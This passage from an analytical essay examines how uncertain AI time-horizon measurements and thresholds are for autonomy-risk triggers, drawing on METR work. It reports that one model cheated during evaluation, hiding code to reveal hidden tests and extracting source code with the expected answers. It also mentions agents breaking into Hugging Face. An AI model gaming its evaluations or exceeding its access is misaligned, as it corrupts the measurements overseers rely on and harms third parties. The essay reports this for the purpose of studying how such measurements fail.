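The figure for forecasts comes from Alexander Barry's March 2026 analysis for METR. On the METR tasks that had both a forecast and later successful timed attempts, 80% of the forecasts were within a factor of four of the length that the timed attempts implied.

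A company can remove some of these differences by specifying its choices in the threshold. Once it names a success rate, for example, reliability no longer adds uncertainty to what the threshold means. Careful wording does not remove estimation error.

### A range around 167 hours

Suppose a company estimates N at 167 hours, METR's working month. It thinks the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3 because of the worker's context, 2 because of estimation error, and 2 because of where the project starts and ends. These numbers are illustrative. The 3 is a guess between "close to 1" and "5 to 18". The 2 for estimation error is about the error you would expect from averaging four independent forecasts, each usually within a factor of 4. The last 2 is for a project that the company has already defined fairly well.

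The factors multiply, so their logarithms add. If the errors are independent, some will probably cancel, and the usual way to combine them is to square the logarithms, add the squares and take the square root:

√((ln 3)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 2)²) = √(1.21 + 0.48 + 0.48) ≈ 1.47

Raising e to the power 1.47 gives a combined factor of about 4.4, so N could be anywhere from about 38 to 730 hours (one working week to more than four working months). If all three errors are in the same direction, the factor is 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, and the range is 14 to 2,000 hours.

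Removing the largest factor, the factor of 3, would reduce the combined factor from 4.4 to 2.7, while removing one of the factors of 2 would reduce it only to 3.7. A company with money for one study should therefore spend it on how much longer a newcomer takes on a long project, which METR's experiment on its own code was too small to measure. The result also depends on having several forecasts. With a single forecast and a factor of 4, the combined factor would be 6.7, and N could be anywhere from 25 to 1,100 hours.

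The errors may well be correlated. An expert who pictures an insider doing the work may also forget the preparation and the failed attempts, and each mistake makes N too short. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the combined factor would be 7.7 and the range 22 to 1,300 hours. Errors can also offset each other, for example when an expert adds time because they know the plan leaves things out. Nobody has measured these correlations for dangerous projects, so the factor of 4.4 is closer to a best case than a cautious estimate.

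Under steady exponential growth, each doubling of the threshold delays its crossing by one doubling time. Raising or lowering the threshold by a factor of 4.4, a little over two doublings, therefore moves the crossing date by eight and a half months if horizons double every four months. At that rate, starting from 16 hours in May 2026, AI's horizon would reach 38 hours in October 2026, 167 hours in mid-2027 and 730 hours in spring 2028. With a seven-month doubling time, the same change in the threshold would move the date by about 15 months.

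Growth may not stay steady. Kwa and colleagues thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the time from then to a one-month horizon. If they are right, the dates at the long end of the range are too late, and the company would lose less time by overestimating N than this calculation suggests.

### The required success rate

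A change in the required success rate can move the threshold further than any of the errors in the example. METR's formula gives the 50% horizon h that an agent needs to complete a task of length t with probability p:

h = t × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

The table applies this to a 167-hour task. The first column of hours uses β = 1. The second uses β = 0.77, the lowest value consistent with the results of Kwa and colleagues.

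| Required success on a 167-hour task | 50% horizon needed, β = 1 | 50% horizon needed, β = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 hours | 10 hours |
| 50% | 167 hours | 167 hours |
| 80% | About 670 hours | About 1,000 hours |
| 90% | About 1,500 hours | About 2,900 hours |
| 98% | About 8,200 hours | About 25,500 hours |

With β = 1, raising the required success rate from 50% to 98% multiplies the required horizon by 49. This is more than five and a half doublings, or almost two years at four months per doubling. The two columns also differ more as the required success rate rises, so a small error in β has little effect at 80% but changes the required horizon threefold at 98%.

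METR has warned against measuring horizons at such high success rates. According to Kwa and colleagues, a 95% or 98% horizon would require a very large set of tasks with almost no scoring errors. If the scoring program is broken on two tasks out of 100, a perfect agent scores 98%. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, because today's agents complete only very short tasks that reliably, and that accurate human times for such tasks are hard to get. The 8,200-hour figure therefore comes from extending a curve into a range where METR has almost no data. It shows how demanding a 98% requirement might be, but a company could not use it to test a model.

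A 98% requirement may also be wrong, since many harmful projects allow repeated attempts. A criminal who can tolerate nine failures for every success might need an agent with a horizon of only 19 hours. A system that hides from investigators may be unable to try again after a mistake, so requiring a high success rate makes more sense in that case.

### How far the AI's measured horizon moves

METR tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got three very different estimates. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it was supposed to pass without seeing. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

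| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The model is well below a 167-hour threshold by METR's standard method, but above it if cheating counts as success. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, or about a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

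Each way of counting runs in which an agent cheats has a problem. Counting them as failures can hide ability, because an agent that steals the answer to a task might also have been able to solve it properly. Counting them as successes gives the agent credit for work it did not do, although finding the flaw it exploited may itself require skills that matter in a cyberattack. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could get different results from the same model.

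METR used other evidence to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI R&D. It relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The conclusion is reasonable, but it depends partly on figures from the company that made the model.

A model's measured horizon also depends on the method of curve fitting. In the March 2026 analysis, Barry tried 11 other ways of fitting a curve to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's 50% horizon of 12 hours varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable methods, and its 80% horizon varied by a factor of 2.

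Barry changed the data to show Claude Opus 4.6 succeeding at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve sloped gently to fit the model's occasional failures on easy tasks, and a gentle slope also predicts more successes on very long ones. Without those failures, the curve was steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

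The method that best predicted results on tasks not used to fit it had the same slope, β, for every model. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is a little over eight hours. This is a good reason to doubt the official figure of 12 hours, although METR's very wide interval includes both figures.

The choice of tasks made a slightly larger difference than the choice of curve. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, and using only those lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few public machine learning research tasks on which the model had done much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Correcting the private-task result for errors in the recorded human times lowered it further, to 5 hours 20 minutes, though Barry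 was very unsure about that correction.

Most of Barry's changes lowered the horizons of recent models, but other corrections would raise them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. They could also be affected if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had.

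Even the software that runs the tests can affect a model's measured horizon. When METR changed that software but kept its old tasks, the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. Some of that increase was probably due to chance, because other models' horizons rose less or fell.

A company can include uncertainty about the AI's measured horizon in the same calculation. If the horizon could be wrong by a factor of 3, again only as an illustration, the combined uncertainty in the ratio of the threshold N to the horizon rises from a factor of 4.4 to a factor of 6.3. A threshold of 167 hours is about 10 times a horizon of 16 hours, but with this uncertainty it could be anywhere from 1.7 to 66 times the horizon. At the low end, the company would have about three months before the horizon reached the threshold.

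### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to state the worker, context, success rate and domain with every figure. Instead of "one month", a company could write "167 hours for a software professional who is new to the project and works without AI, at 50% reliability, on work that a program can check". Fithian also recommends publishing diagnostic plots with each horizon, so readers can see how well human time predicts the AI's results. Stating these details takes little extra work for new measurements, but many existing records do not say how much the workers knew beforehand, so a company would have to leave those records out or collect the information again. The company would also have to give up using a single number for all AI autonomy.

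Using one threshold for every domain would make N more uncertain. If the company added the factor of 20 for easily checked software to the three factors in the example, the combined factor would be 28, and N could be anywhere from 6 to 4,700 hours. Separate thresholds avoid this added uncertainty, but the conversion between tests and real work may still change over time. Naam argues that the gap between the two is widening, because the 80% horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish a trend, but they are a reason to check any conversion factor regularly.

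A company can also publish a range, as METR did for the length of tasks the AI could complete in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure, but it does not determine when the company should act. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would take about 17 months to grow from 38 hours to 730. A company that had not decided in advance what to do during those months could argue at any point that the danger was still ahead.

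Setting the trigger below the lowest credible estimate solves that problem, but the company must first define "credible" numerically. If each factor in the example covers 80% of cases and the errors are log-normal, the combined range also covers 80%, so there is a one in ten chance that N is below 38 hours. To have only a one in 40 chance that N is below the trigger, the company would have to set the trigger at about 18 hours. METR had already measured a model at 16 hours or more in May 2026, so this trigger would have gone off almost immediately.

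The drawback of a low trigger is false alarms. If N is 167 hours, a trigger at 38 hours comes eight and a half months before the danger, and if N is 730 hours, it comes 17 months before. During that time the company pays for extra security, releases models more slowly and restricts what customers can do with them. Several alarms with no visible danger could also lead the company to raise the threshold just as the danger became real.

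Using the upper end of the AI's interval makes false alarms more likely. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours, so the model would have set off a 38-hour trigger in February 2026, although METR's best estimate was only 12 hours. For AI R&D automation, that would probably have been a false alarm, since METR later estimated that development at Anthropic was only about twice as fast as in previous years. For cyber operations, the alarm is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months later.

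A low trigger is easier to test. In May, METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so evaluators could test a trigger near that level far better than one at 167 hours. Kinniment and colleagues have since added longer tasks, but Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates. Tests can therefore reach higher thresholds, but the horizons they produce have more estimation error.

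Requiring evidence from several kinds of project protects against a test that suits a model unusually well or badly. The company has to decide whether to act when an agent passes any of the tests or only when it passes all of them. Suppose there are three independent tests, each with a 10% chance of giving a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real danger. Acting on any one of them would raise the chance of a false alarm to 27% and cut the chance of missing a danger to 0.1%. Waiting for all three would swap those figures. Real tests are not independent, because strong models tend to do well on many of them, so the two rules would differ less in practice.

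How many tests an agent must pass to cross the threshold should depend on the danger. An agent that can carry out a serious cyberattack is dangerous even if it cannot do research, so passing the cyber test should be enough. Fully automating AI research requires good judgement as well as good engineering, so a company could reasonably wait for agents to pass tests of both. METR's November update includes some tests of judgement, and in one of them models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

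Testing several kinds of project is also the most expensive remedy. A single time-horizon evaluation takes METR about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. If four METR researchers worked full-time on the 11-week study of Anthropic that The Indian Express describes, the study took about 1,760 hours and cost about $250,000 at the rate Kwa and colleagues use for an expert's time. Its findings describe one company in one month, so anyone relying on them would have to pay for much of the work again as the models improved.
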